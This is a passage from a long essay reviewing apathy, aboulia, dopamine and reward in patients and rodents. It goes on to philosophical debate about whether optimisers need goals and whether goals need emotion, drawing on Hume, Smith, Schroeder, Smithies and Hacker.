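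The evidence that emotional evaluation survived is less secure. With 13 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in sweating. The comparison group may not have responded normally to reward, since *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* links apathy in Parkinson's disease to a weak response to reward. Still, whatever the people with Parkinson's disease felt about the money was enough to make them squeeze harder for more of it, and the other patients sweated about as much without squeezing harder. A bigger problem is that sweating indicates arousal but not what kind of arousal. A patient might respond to the sight of a large banknote because it is striking, without wanting it.

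These patients and people with vmPFC damage show something like a double dissociation between bodily arousal and effort. Patients with vmPFC damage did not sweat before risky draws in the gambling task, but others with this damage worked more readily for larger rewards. Schmidt's patients sweated in response to the money but did not work harder for more of it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were different and expecting a possible loss is not the same as seeing how much you could win. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that bodily arousal is what makes people put in effort.

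Failing to squeeze harder for money also occurs outside auto-activation deficit. *Why Don't You Try Harder?* reports that money affected grip less in people with major depression than in healthy people. When more money was at stake, the depressed patients felt they were making more effort for the force they produced, while healthy people felt they were making less. People who are sad and believe they are trying can therefore show the same behaviour.

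### KD, who got a job on a dopamine drug

If the connection between reward and action has failed, a drug might restore it. Adam, Leff and colleagues tried this with KD, a 41-year-old man who had had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of the brain (*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, 2013).

KD had been outgoing, but his friends now found him boring. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet after moving flat he never set up his music system, because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He scored 8 out of 12 on an apathy scale, where scores above 4 are abnormal, but did not score as depressed on any of three questionnaires.

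The researchers measured his response to reward with two games that tracked his eyes. In one, a traffic light turned from red to amber to green, and KD had to look at a target as soon as it was green. He won

reward = 150p × e^(−*t*/100)

where *t* is the delay in milliseconds after the green light. Preparing an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds, so a player who waits for green wins at most about 20p. A player who guesses when the light will change and looks after 50 milliseconds wins 91p. Looking before green costs 10p. The amber light lasted a slightly different time on each turn, so large winnings required some risk.

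Healthy people moved early on 42% of turns, and about half of those guesses paid off. KD moved early on only 8%. In the other game, a target appeared on the left or right, and looking at it quickly earned money on one side only. Healthy people were a little faster towards the side that paid, but KD was not. A dislike of risk might explain his result in the first game but not the second, which had no penalties.

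Adam and colleagues then gave KD levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. An hour after the first dose, he began to take more risks in the traffic-light game, moving early on 43% of turns by the end of the session. Healthy people who played again without the drug did not take more risks, and levodopa did not affect the winnings of healthy people who took it. KD later stopped levodopa, took nothing for four weeks and then started ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

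| | Extra speed towards the side that paid | Average winnings per turn with the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people, first session | 13 milliseconds | 18p |
| KD before treatment | 1 millisecond | 14p |
| KD after months on levodopa | 36 milliseconds | 23p |
| KD after four weeks without drugs | No reliable difference | 14p |
| KD on ropinirole | 25 milliseconds | 27p |

His life improved as well, moderately on levodopa and markedly on ropinirole. He talked more freely, took an interest in what was going on around him and found a job. His apathy score fell to 4, in the normal range.

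KD relapsed without the drugs, so practice probably does not explain his results in the games. It is less certain that the drugs enabled him to get the job, because he knew when he was taking them, and Adam and colleagues describe a relapse in his eye movements but not in his daily life. Levodopa also does not help everyone with this condition. The games recorded only how reward affected KD's movements, so the drugs may have made money matter more to him, or made it easier for him to act on how much it already mattered.

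### Three kinds of apathy

Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois (2006), in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, define apathy as a reduction in voluntary, purposeful behaviour that people generate themselves. They divide it by cause:

| Kind of apathy | What goes wrong | Typical damage | Why nobody makes dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Emotional signals do not influence behaviour | Lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes, and connected parts of the basal ganglia | The thought of dinner has no pull |
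| Cognitive | The person can't work out a plan | Upper outer parts of the frontal lobes, and connected parts of the basal ganglia | Shopping and cooking are too much to organise |
| Auto-activation | Thoughts and actions do not start without a prompt | Globus pallidus on both sides | Dinner does not come to mind until somebody mentions it |

The division is useful because it shows that a person can stop pursuing goals for reasons other than a loss of emotion, but the categories overlap. Schmidt's patients had auto-activation deficit, yet in the experiment their response to money did not influence their grip, which fits Levy and Dubois's definition of emotional apathy. The difference may be partly one of severity, since Levy and Dubois regard auto-activation deficit as the most severe form of apathy.

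### Lost emotion or a lost connection

Someone who thinks that goals need emotion can point out that these patients seem to lose both. Ali-Chérif and colleagues, who treated the Corsican woman, wrote that relatives regularly notice great indifference in these patients. In *Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction*, Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues (1991) compared two patients with strokes in the thalamus to robots, because the patients hardly reacted emotionally and needed constant programming from outside.

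Yet a patient with a blank face may still feel emotion. The police officer's face was stiff and he walked like someone with Parkinson's disease, so he may have felt more than he could show. Habib himself allows that emotional experience might survive the loss of its expression. Laplane and Dubois found that their patients reacted appropriately to good and bad news, though only briefly. Inertia could also cause some of the indifference. If Minsky is right that conflicts between goals give rise to emotions, a person who pursues nothing will have less to be emotional about.

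Alternatively, patients may still evaluate things, but the evaluation no longer leads to action. Schmidt's experiment supports this most directly, and the woman who felt the heat on the beach without moving fits it well. But it can't fully explain the police officer's behaviour. If he had lost only the connection between evaluation and action, he should still have enjoyed his favourite dish more than others when someone served it to him, and he showed no sign of doing so. His ability to evaluate things was probably impaired, perhaps more than in Schmidt's patients.

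Even if some patients have lost only the connection, they are not examples of people pursuing goals without emotion. They would have emotion but do little to pursue goals, which would show that emotion is not sufficient for goal-directed behaviour. It could still be necessary. But the defender could no longer use aboulia as evidence for that, since patients who stop acting may do so for some reason other than a lack of emotion.

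### Whose goal is it?

The businessman did not decide to play bridge. Somebody else gave him that aim and got him started, but he must have pursued goals once he was playing. Playing bridge well is goal-directed by any ordinary definition, because a player has to work out which tricks to win, pick cards that will win them and change the plan when an opponent does something unexpected.

It is harder to say whether he had made that aim his own. People often adopt goals from others. An employee who writes a report because the boss asked for one still has the goal of finishing it, and usually carries on after the boss leaves the room. The salesman with the thalamic strokes stopped whatever he was doing as soon as the encouragement stopped, which suggests that the goal lasted only as long as the prompt. People with goals of their own also refuse some requests. Researchers could test for this by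 asking patients to do something they used to hate, or by having two people make incompatible requests, and seeing whether the patients comply with everything equally.

The professor seems to have had at least a few aims of his own, since he made himself get up and eat. KD's aims seem to have returned, although he may have wanted to work all along and been unable to act on that wish.

Many patients with auto-activation deficit would go shopping if somebody told them to, contrary to the sceptic in the LessWrong thread, who expected a person in standby mode to take a shopping list and go on sitting there. They might well stop in front of the cereal, as the man did with his lawn mower. To a passer-by, such a patient would look much like EVR comparing brands, but asking what they were thinking about would distinguish them. EVR would have talked at length about the cereal. The patient with auto-activation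 deficit would probably answer "nothing" and then pick up a box, because being spoken to had prompted them to act.

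## Animals that enjoy food but do not seek it

The retired police officer who never asked for food also seemed to enjoy every dish equally, so nobody could tell whether he had lost the drive to eat, the pleasure of eating or both. Researchers can separate drive from pleasure more clearly in animals, because they can remove a single chemical from the brain, control what the animal tastes and film how it reacts.

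Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, bred mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. A few weeks after birth, the mice became inactive and stopped drinking ("adipsic") and eating ("aphagic"). Without treatment they starved, even with tasty food in the cage. Injections of levodopa, the drug KD took, made them active within minutes, and they ate more than normal mice. With continued injections they grew almost normally. The brain circuits for feeding must therefore have developed without dopamine, though the mice needed dopamine to use them properly.

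Their bodies still respond to a lack of energy. *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) describes giving the mice insulin, which lowers blood sugar, or a drug that stops cells from using sugar. Either one makes normal mice eat. The mice without dopamine adjusted their blood sugar in broadly the normal way but did not eat.

### Where dopamine restores feeding

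In *Dopamine production in the caudate putamen restores feeding in dopamine-deficient mice*, Szczypka and colleagues (2001) used gene therapy to let the mice make dopamine in only one part of the striatum. When they treated the caudate putamen, which includes the upper striatum, the mice ate ordinary food again and built nests. When they treated the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, the mice explored again. Either treatment restored a preference for sugar, so preferring sugar and eating enough to live seem to depend on partly different processes. Neither treatment fully restored coordination or the ability to start moving.

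Mice without dopamine might fail to work for food only because they can't move enough. Siobhan Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, avoided this problem by giving such mice caffeine, which makes them move and eat. The researchers first gave the mice levodopa and taught them to press levers for food. They then changed the rules so that only the lever under a blinking light delivered food. Mice on levodopa came to prefer that lever, but mice on caffeine did not. Mice on caffeine were also slower to collect the pellets they earned.

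The mice on caffeine may have failed to learn which lever delivered food, although mice without dopamine had learned where to find food in an earlier maze experiment. Either way, being able to move and eat was not enough to make them choose the action that brought food. Another group of mice, given gene therapy that restored dopamine mainly in the upper striatum, pressed as much as normal mice, even when they had to press up to 300 times for six pellets.

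### Reading a rat's face

These experiments don't show whether the mice enjoyed food. Many neuroscientists used to think that dopamine produces pleasure. If so, animals without it might stop eating because food no longer tasted good. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) tested this in rats.

The researchers injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and used a stomach tube to feed those that stopped eating. They excluded any rat that began to eat on its own, because they wanted to know whether animals that no longer eat voluntarily still feel pleasure. Twelve rats never ate on their own during the first series of tests. Eight of these had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the caudate putamen, and three of the eight had lost more than 99% in both the caudate putamen and the nucleus accumbens.

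Through a thin tube, the researchers dripped a millilitre of sugar water or bitter quinine into each rat's mouth over a minute. A camera filmed the rat's face in a mirror under the transparent floor. The researchers then watched the film in slow motion and sorted the reactions:

| Type of reaction | What the rat does |
|---|---|
| Liking | Sticks its tongue out rhythmically or to the side, or licks its paws |
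| Disliking | Gapes, rubs its chin, washes its face, flails or treads with its forepaws, or moves about |
| Neutral | Moves its mouth rhythmically, lets the liquid drip out, or grooms itself in the usual way |

The researchers counted each gape separately, but counted rhythmic tongue movements once for every two seconds they lasted and paw licking once for every five. Otherwise, the most frequent movements would have dominated the score.

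The rats without dopamine reacted much like normal rats. Both groups showed more liking for strong sugar water than for weak, and mostly disliked quinine. The eight rats that had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the caudate putamen made more liking reactions to sugar than normal rats did, an average of 5.9 compared with 3.3. The three rats with the most complete loss did not show this increase, so the increase may not mean much, but losing dopamine clearly had not made sugar unpleasant.

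### Why the reactions might measure liking

Newborn babies, apes and monkeys also make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes, and some of their reactions resemble those of rats. People enjoy sweet food more when they are hungry and salty food more when their bodies lack salt, and rats' liking reactions increase under the same conditions. Because the tube puts the taste straight into the mouth, a rat can show that it likes something without going to get it.

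The movements could still be a reflex, since rats make them even after surgery disconnects the forebrain from the brainstem. But those rats can't learn to dislike a taste followed by illness, so Berridge and Robinson tested whether rats without dopamine could learn this. They gave the rats a new sweet drink, followed by an injection that made them ill. After three rounds, rats with and without dopamine both showed much more dislike of the drink they had liked at first.

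Diazepam, a tranquilliser that increases normal rats' liking for sweet tastes, had a similar effect on the rats without dopamine. Their forebrains could evidently still influence their reactions, and their evaluation of a taste could improve or worsen. The experiments were small, but a disconnected forebrain would not explain why their reactions changed after illness.

### Seeking more without liking more

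Berridge calls the motivation to get a reward "wanting" and the pleasure it gives "liking". He uses quotation marks to show that neither has to be conscious. If the two are separate, researchers should also be able to increase "wanting" without changing "liking".

Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat avidly. Berridge and Valenstein found that it did not increase the rats' liking reactions to food and, if anything, increased their disliking reactions. Hunger, by contrast, increases both eating and liking. Berridge and Robinson suggest that the stimulation activates dopamine systems without activating the systems for pleasure.

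*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (Peciña and colleagues, 2003) describes mice with a mutation that leaves 70% more dopamine than normal in the gaps between neurons. These mice ate and drank more than normal mice. When they had to run along a passage for something sweet, they left the starting box sooner, paused less and were harder to distract. But they did not make more liking reactions to sugar than normal mice did.

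Other chemicals do affect liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) maps a small area near the base of the forebrain where injecting drugs that act on opioid or orexin receptors increases liking reactions to sugar. The researchers used the same kind of mouth tube as in the 1998 experiments.

The animals with increased wanting still had normal liking for sugar, so these results don't show that an animal will seek food it takes no pleasure in. Damage to a small part of the ventral pallidum makes rats react to sweet food with disgust and stop eating. The rats may need some pleasure to keep eating, or the disgust may stop them. The animal experiments therefore provide a clear case of liking food without seeking it, but not of the reverse.

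### People who want something without noticing a feeling

People, unlike rats, can report what they feel. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them. It also reports that people with Parkinson's disease gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic towards such things. These results support the rat experiments, because the ratings don't depend on interpreting facial movements.

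Wanting may also change without any feeling that people can report. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes an experiment he ran with Winkielman and another colleague. They showed people happy, angry or neutral faces too briefly to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty people who had seen happy faces poured and drank more, and were willing to pay more for the drink, than those who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. The faces did not change how people rated their mood. They affected only people who were already thirsty, so they seem to have strengthened or weakened an existing motivation without creating a new one.

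This result needs independent confirmation. In 2024, Robinson and Berridge still cited only the original experiment as evidence for it, and other laboratories have failed to reproduce many similar findings about unnoticed cues. A mood rating can also miss a slight or brief feeling.

Drug studies provide separate evidence. In one study, cocaine users could press a button that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel or a button that delivered salt water. They said that both were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

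These users were not pursuing a goal in the strict sense, because they did not expect one button to bring a better result than the other. Wanting in Berridge's sense can therefore influence behaviour without giving a person an aim, which makes it a poor substitute for the kind of goal EVR had when he planned his travel firm.

Brain stimulation may sometimes produce a more definite aim. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (Koszeghy and Passecker, 2026) quotes a report on two patients with electrodes in the lower striatum. A minute after doctors switched on the current, one patient noticed no change but said that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after his operation. The other reported no change in her depression but said she wanted to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed 12 years earlier. Koszeghy and Passecker take this as a sign that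 the lower striatum helps people commit to specific goals. But a visitor to Cologne may well decide to see the cathedral without brain stimulation, and two anecdotes can't rule out that explanation.

### Movement and effort

Difficulty with movement can't easily explain why rats without dopamine do not eat food under their noses. The simplest objection to the animal experiments is that animals without dopamine move badly, but Berridge and Robinson reply that the rats can still walk, chew and swallow under some conditions, and groom themselves as much as normal rats.

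The objection is stronger for the mice. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that mice that had gone 72 hours without levodopa still fed about as often and for about as long as normal mice, but ate less. They also had trouble with hard pellets, so the researchers gave them a soft gel. The researchers concluded that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat. If this is right, these mice starve at least partly because they eat inefficiently. They may still have too little motivation to work for food, since eating gel in the cage takes less motivation than finding and pressing the right lever.

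Dopamine may also affect how much effort animals will make rather than how attractive they find the reward. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments by Salamone and colleagues in which changing dopamine did not alter which food animals preferred when food was freely available. When they had to work for their preferred food, animals with more dopamine worked harder. If so, in the formula Lockwood and colleagues used for squeezing a handle, dopamine would change *K*, the dislike of effort, but not the value of the reward.

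This explanation explains the lever experiments well, but it is less convincing for rats that won't eat food right in front of them, unless eating itself has become too much effort. On either account, an animal can like the taste of sugar and do nothing to get it.

### Do facial reactions show felt pleasure?

Berridge and Robinson say that they do not measure the experience of pleasure. Rats with a disconnected forebrain and babies born without most of their forebrain make the same facial movements as rats without dopamine. Berridge and Robinson think that some of these reactions almost certainly occur without feeling. An evaluative response can survive the loss of dopamine, but nobody knows whether the rats that lost it felt pleasure.

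Unlike facial reactions, licking patterns suggest that blocking dopamine may reduce liking. Animals normally lick a sweeter liquid in longer bursts. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that drugs which block one type of dopamine receptor shorten the bursts, just as diluting the sugar would. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that licking depends on wanting as well as liking, because an animal has to approach the spout and drink voluntarily.

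The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because its supporters could say the same about almost any measure that changes with dopamine. The ratings from people with Parkinson's disease are useful because rating a milkshake after tasting it requires little seeking.

Dopamine also responds to whether a taste is good or bad. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens while rats received sugar or quinine through a mouth tube. Release was higher on a randomly chosen sugar trial than on a randomly chosen quinine trial about 81% of the time. It was also correlated with how the rats reacted. Dopamine could respond to liking without producing it, which would explain why rats with almost no dopamine can still tell a good taste from a bad one.

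### Is wanting an emotion?

Someone who thinks pursuing goals requires emotion could accept all these results and say that wanting is itself an emotion. Berridge treats emotion and motivation as overlapping, and asks whether fear is an emotion, a motivation or both. Wanting has some features of an emotion, since it makes particular things attractive and pushes the animal towards them. It also often comes with a feeling, as when someone craves a cigarette.

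Others define emotion more narrowly. Berridge quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who used to describe the amygdala as part of a fear system but now argues that conscious feeling is the essence of emotion. By that definition, the cocaine users' preference for one button was not emotional, because they reported no feeling that could explain it.

Liking the taste of food is not enough to make these animals seek it. They also need drive, which dopamine normally supports, although caffeine can get mice to eat without dopamine. If drive counts as an emotion, these animals do need emotion to seek food. But that emotion can't be the pleasure of eating, because this pleasure seems to survive in rats that would starve unless they were fed.

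## Whether minds need goals and goals need feeling

The defender in the LessWrong thread argued that minds are optimisers, that optimisers need goals and that goals need emotion. The last claim is much easier to defend if wanting counts as an emotion. The sceptic granted the first two, but they depend heavily on what "optimiser" and "goal" mean.

### Three kinds of optimiser

| What makes something an optimiser | Everyday example | What would count against it in a patient |
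|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour tends towards certain outcomes | A thermostat keeping a room warm | Going without food when food is available |
| Its choices fit a consistent ranking | A shopper who always buys the cheapest jam | Repeatedly choosing A over B, B over C and C over A |
| It represents a goal and plans for it | Someone booking a table for Friday | Having no aims when alone, or working for something they no longer want |

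The retired police officer who went more than 24 hours without asking for food is evidence that human behaviour doesn't always tend towards staying fed. But for almost any behaviour, an observer can find an outcome it tends towards. If a man sits in a chair all day, the observer can say his behaviour tends towards staying in the chair. The claim that behaviour tends towards an outcome is testable only if researchers pick the outcome before they look at the behaviour.

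Whether someone's choices fit a ranking is easier to test, and people with vmPFC damage mostly pass. Yu and colleagues note that only about 5% of the possible combinations of choice percentages for five items pass their test, though people who choose at random also pass. Patients might have failed if they had chosen by separate learned rules, such as always taking the dark chocolate when the other bar has nuts. Passing doesn't show that a person has a goal in mind, since the jam shopper may be acting out of habit.

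EVR's travel firm and S.M.'s plan to rent a film are good evidence that both patients represented goals. The best evidence that a mind doesn't need such goals comes from people with auto-activation deficit, who say they think about nothing when they are alone. If these reports are accurate, a person can be awake for hours without planning anything.

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers imagines a more extreme case, "pure thinkers", who are conscious and have rich thoughts, for example about mathematics, but have no sensations, feelings or motivation to act. He admits that reaching a conclusion is arguably a mental action, so a pure thinker may at least want to think. The patients are better evidence than pure thinkers because it isn't clear that a being could think about mathematics without any such desire.

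Whether an optimiser needs a goal depends on the kind of optimiser. If it only has to behave in a way that tends towards some outcome, its "goal" may be just that outcome. In this sense a thermostat has a goal, though it doesn't care about the temperature. An optimiser that has to plan needs a goal by definition.

The defender's argument works only if "goal" means the same thing throughout, and no single meaning makes every step convincing. The step from goals to emotion relies on the idea that having a goal means caring about some outcomes more than others, which is plausible for people who plan but not for thermostats. Yet the claim that all minds are optimisers is most plausible when "optimiser" is defined loosely enough to include thermostats.

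### Why a hungry donkey might not move

An agent stuck between options seems to be failing to optimise. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves midway between two identical piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. It is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, though it does not appear in his surviving works. Aristotle had already mentioned a man who is equally hungry and thirsty and stays where he is, between food and drink.

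The donkey could be stuck because the piles are equally good, because they are good in ways it can't compare, or because it never stops comparing. Small changes to the situation would help to tell these apart:

| Why the donkey stays put | Effect of adding a carrot to one pile | What else might get it moving |
|---|---|---|
| It is indifferent | It goes to that pile | A coin toss |
| It can't compare the options, as with hay and water | It may still be stuck, because a slightly better meal does not settle how food compares with drink | Deciding which need matters more |
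| It has no rule for when to stop | It may have one more thing to consider | A deadline, or someone leading it to a pile |

Damasio's patient was probably indifferent between the two appointment dates and also had no rule for when to stop comparing them. EVR's case is harder to classify because the features he compared when choosing a restaurant, such as menu and seating, don't share an obvious common scale. Nobody tested whether a small improvement to one restaurant, such as a free dessert, would have led him to choose it.

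People with vmPFC damage can usually choose between options they value about equally, and they choose quickly between chocolate bars they like about the same. In the drift diffusion model, noise alone will eventually settle a choice between two options of exactly equal value. Because these patients' decisions are noisier, they should be less likely than healthy people to get stuck between two equally good options.

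Someone can get stuck on a decision and still have a goal and plans for it. EVR could not have spent the evening comparing restaurants unless he was looking for one. Getting stuck doesn't make his choices inconsistent either, since he made no choice. But if he was stuck because he could not compare the restaurants, he had no complete ranking of them. Economists usually require a complete ranking, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent.

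Getting stuck counts against the claim that behaviour tends towards good outcomes, because the time and petrol used are part of the outcome. Suppose EVR is choosing between two restaurants, and each is equally likely to give him an evening worth £18 or £22. If he picks one at random, he gets £20 on average. If he knew in advance what each evening would be worth, he would get £22 unless both were worth £18, which happens a quarter of the time, so his average would be £21. Knowing is therefore worth only £1 to him, and driving round to inspect the restaurants could easily cost more.

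A sensible optimiser would stop comparing options when the likely gain no longer justified the time. But working this out also takes time, so the optimiser would then have to work out whether that calculation was worth doing, and so on. Something other than another calculation has to end the process.

### Emotion as a limit on deliberation

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon considers how a mind that can do only a little at a time should manage several goals. He lists four ways to stop working on a goal. A person can achieve it, settle for a good enough result, run out of time and take the best option so far, or give up after trying everything they know. Simon calls running out of time "impatience", but the rule does not have to involve a feeling, since a computer program with a time limit would fit his description.

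In Simon's theory, emotion has the separate role of interrupting what a person is doing when something more urgent comes up, as when a reader smells smoke. The interruption changes which goal gets attention, but the person must already have a need or goal that the smoke threatens. EVR had trouble stopping, while the young woman who felt the sun's heat but kept lying in it had more trouble with interruption.

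In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), Ronald de Sousa argued that emotion helps people decide what to think about. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider the age of the waiter or the colour of the door. They can't check every fact to see whether it matters, because the checking would never end. De Sousa thinks emotions make some facts stand out and keep others from coming to mind. Dylan Evans (2002) called this general idea the "search hypothesis" and argued that it describes what emotions typically do, not what they are.

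In *Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, pjeby quotes a similar claim, that emotions "reduce and limit our reasoning" and so make it possible. A patient who lost this limit would still have a goal but pursue it inefficiently.

The search hypothesis fits the man with the appointment book very well. It fits the laboratory evidence less well, because people with vmPFC damage usually choose quickly and seem less determined than healthy people to find the best option. Its supporters could reply that laboratory tasks already limit the search. To test this, researchers could let patients choose from a long restaurant guide, with and without a kitchen timer. If the timer worked as well as normal emotion, it would show that the patients lacked a stopping rule, and that the rule need not be emotional.

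The LessWrong thread compared a person without emotion to a computer, and the same patients have come up in discussions of machine learning. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever recalled a man who felt no emotion after brain damage and took hours to choose his socks. The man, whom he did not name, closely resembles EVR, but EVR had a tumour instead of the "stroke or an accident" Sutskever mentioned, kept some emotion and is better known for struggling to choose restaurants. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that the man may have kept some emotion and that the damage may have affected his thinking directly. Sutskever likened emotion to a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess program with a value function can learn from losing a piece before the game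 ends. He added that anything a value function can do is possible without one, only more slowly. The goal of winning comes from how the programmers score the game, so on this analogy emotion helps a mind pursue its goals but does not supply them. A defender of the view that goals need feeling could reply that human emotion is more like the score than the value function. The patient's trouble with socks doesn't settle that, because he was still trying to get dressed.

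### Hume's passions and later theories of desire

"Goals need emotion" could be a claim about how human brains work or about what it means to have a goal. Studies of patients with brain lesions can test the first claim, but judging whether an aim without feeling would really be a goal requires a theory of what goals or desires are.

The defender quoted David Hume's line that reason is the slave of the passions. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A man may work out that there is bread in the cupboard, but he will get up only if he wants something that the bread would give him. This gives the defender less support than it seems to, because Hume counts as passions some states that involve little feeling. Besides hunger, he includes "calm" passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, which "produce little emotion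 in the mind". People notice these mostly through their effects and easily mistake them for reason.

A patient could therefore lose much feeling and still have everything Hume thinks action requires. EVR's interest in restaurants and business may have been what Hume called a calm passion. Immanuel Kant gives better support to the view that goals need feeling. Chalmers quotes a lecture in which Kant says that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would recognise objects without being moved by them, however much they knew.

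Some modern philosophers keep Hume's division between belief and desire but no longer require desire to involve feeling. Michael Smith argued in 1987 that the two differ in how they respond to the facts. When someone sees that there is no milk in the fridge, a belief that there is some tends to disappear, while a desire for there to be some tends to persist and disposes them to buy it. They can have that disposition without feeling anything about the milk.

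The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning the radios on. If a desire is only a disposition to act, he has a desire to turn on radios. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, thinks this is wrong, because a desire should give a person some reason to act and this man has none. Chalmers thinks the man does want the radios on and has some reason to act, though not a good one. The patient who felt he had to count until he reached a multiple of nine is perhaps the nearest real case. Most people would call his counting a compulsion, which suggests that having a goal takes more than a disposition to act.

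Timothy Schroeder proposed a different account in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He distinguishes three things that usually go together: being motivated to get something, being pleased to get it, and having a brain that treats getting it as a reward. "Reward" here means a learning signal that makes a person more likely to repeat what led to it. Schroeder thinks that desiring something consists in the brain treating it as a reward, and that motivation and pleasure are typical effects of desire. On his account, a patient who neither seeks nor enjoys dinner might still want it. To find out, researchers would have to check whether dinner still acted as a reward in learning.

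Smithies argues for a theory much closer to the defender's view. He thinks that wanting something for its own sake disposes a person to feel pleased when they imagine having it. The person need not be pleased at the moment. In his view, unrequited love is bittersweet because it is pleasant to imagine the beloved's affection but unpleasant to know it is absent.

Even this theory doesn't imply that people need feeling to pursue goals. Smithies accepts that a belief can move someone to act without a desire, and that a being with no feelings might be motivated to make money or advance science. He denies only that it would want these things and that its motivation would give it a reason to pursue them. The professor who made himself get up and eat would fit this description if he really felt no pleasure at the thought of anything his efforts might achieve.

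### Whether hunger is an emotion

The philosopher Peter Hacker thinks that neuroscientists often confuse hunger with emotion. In *The Conceptual Framework for the Investigation of Emotions*, he criticises Edmund Rolls for this, whose work on emotion uses hunger, thirst and lust as central examples. Hacker also thinks that Damasio mistakes the bodily changes that sometimes accompany an emotion for the emotion itself.

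Hacker describes hunger as a blend of a sensation in the belly and a desire for food. The desire usually grows with the sensation, goes away after a meal and comes back later. A hungry animal needs no particular belief to want food, but fear of tomorrow's exam has a specific object and depends on believing that the exam threatens something the person cares about. The strength of that fear may show less in a racing heart than in how hard the person tries to avoid the exam.

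One of Hacker's contrasts is doubtful. He says hunger has no specific object, so nobody can be hungry for dessert but not for the main course. Yet the healthy people in Reber's experiment ate a bowlful of one food, lost interest in it and kept working for the other. Hacker could reply that they were no longer hungry and just wanted something sweet. That reply would keep hunger separate from emotion, but it would mean much of what gets people to eat isn't hunger in his sense.

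If he is right about the general distinction, hunger is a real exception to the claim that goals need emotion. But it is a limited one, because appetites supply only a few kinds of goal. Hunger does not explain, for example, EVR's plan to drive wealthy people around in a motor home.

The theories disagree about what a hungry person needs in order to have a goal, and about what someone needs in order to follow a shopping list:

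| | Hunger | Following a shopping list |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | A passion, so it can move someone to act | Requires some passion, perhaps only a calm wish to be helpful |
| Smith | Involves a desire if it disposes the person to get food | Requires a disposition to get the items, with or without feeling |
| Schroeder | Involves a desire if the brain treats food as a reward | Requires that something about the errand, such as the food or someone's thanks, acts as a reward, if the shopper wants to do it |
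| Smithies | Involves a desire if the thought of eating tends to please the person | Possible without wanting the items, if a belief is enough to move the shopper |
| Hacker | An appetite, not an emotion | Requires the shopper to care about the errand for some reason, if they are to do it well |

A patient with auto-activation deficit who shops only when told to is a hard case for Smith's theory. A disposition can exist without showing, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The patient may have wanted groceries all along and needed a prompt to act on that desire, or the prompt may have created the desire, and their behaviour in the shop would be the same either way.

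### Caring as the common cause

Hacker objects to Damasio that people can have emotions without any noticeable bodily change. Someone can fear that inflation will rise without their heart speeding up, or remain grateful for a favour for decades without sweating whenever they think of it. Even when the body reacts, the reaction doesn't identify the emotion. A blush can come from shame or love, and it counts as a blush of shame because the person is ashamed of something.

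He also argues that people can't learn what is good or bad from their bodily reactions. A person knows that an act is unjust because it violates someone's rights, not because their face feels hot. This is a fair objection to treating the body as a source of moral knowledge, but a weaker one to the idea that bodily signals speed up decisions. Damasio's markers can work unnoticed, so people don't have to infer anything from a hot face. Whether the markers do work this way is an empirical question, and the evidence from people with spinal injuries is more relevant to it than the meaning of "emotion".

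Hacker distinguishes brief emotional disturbances from lasting attitudes, such as love for a child, which appear in what people do over many years. Measuring how much someone sweats while looking at pictures could reveal only the disturbances, so EVR's calm reaction to pictures of burning houses would be little evidence of his lasting attitudes. But if pursuing something for years is itself the sign of an emotional attitude, no lesion study could ever show a patient pursuing long-term goals without emotion. Researchers would need some other sign of the attitude, such as being glad when things go well.

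Hacker suggests that Damasio may be right that emotion and the pursuit of goals are connected but wrong about how. Perhaps the brain damage reduces patients' ability to care about things, or to go on caring about them. People don't feel emotions about things they don't care about, and they don't pursue goals efficiently unless they care about reaching them. Reduced caring would then cause both the loss of emotion and the trouble with goals, rather than the first causing the second.

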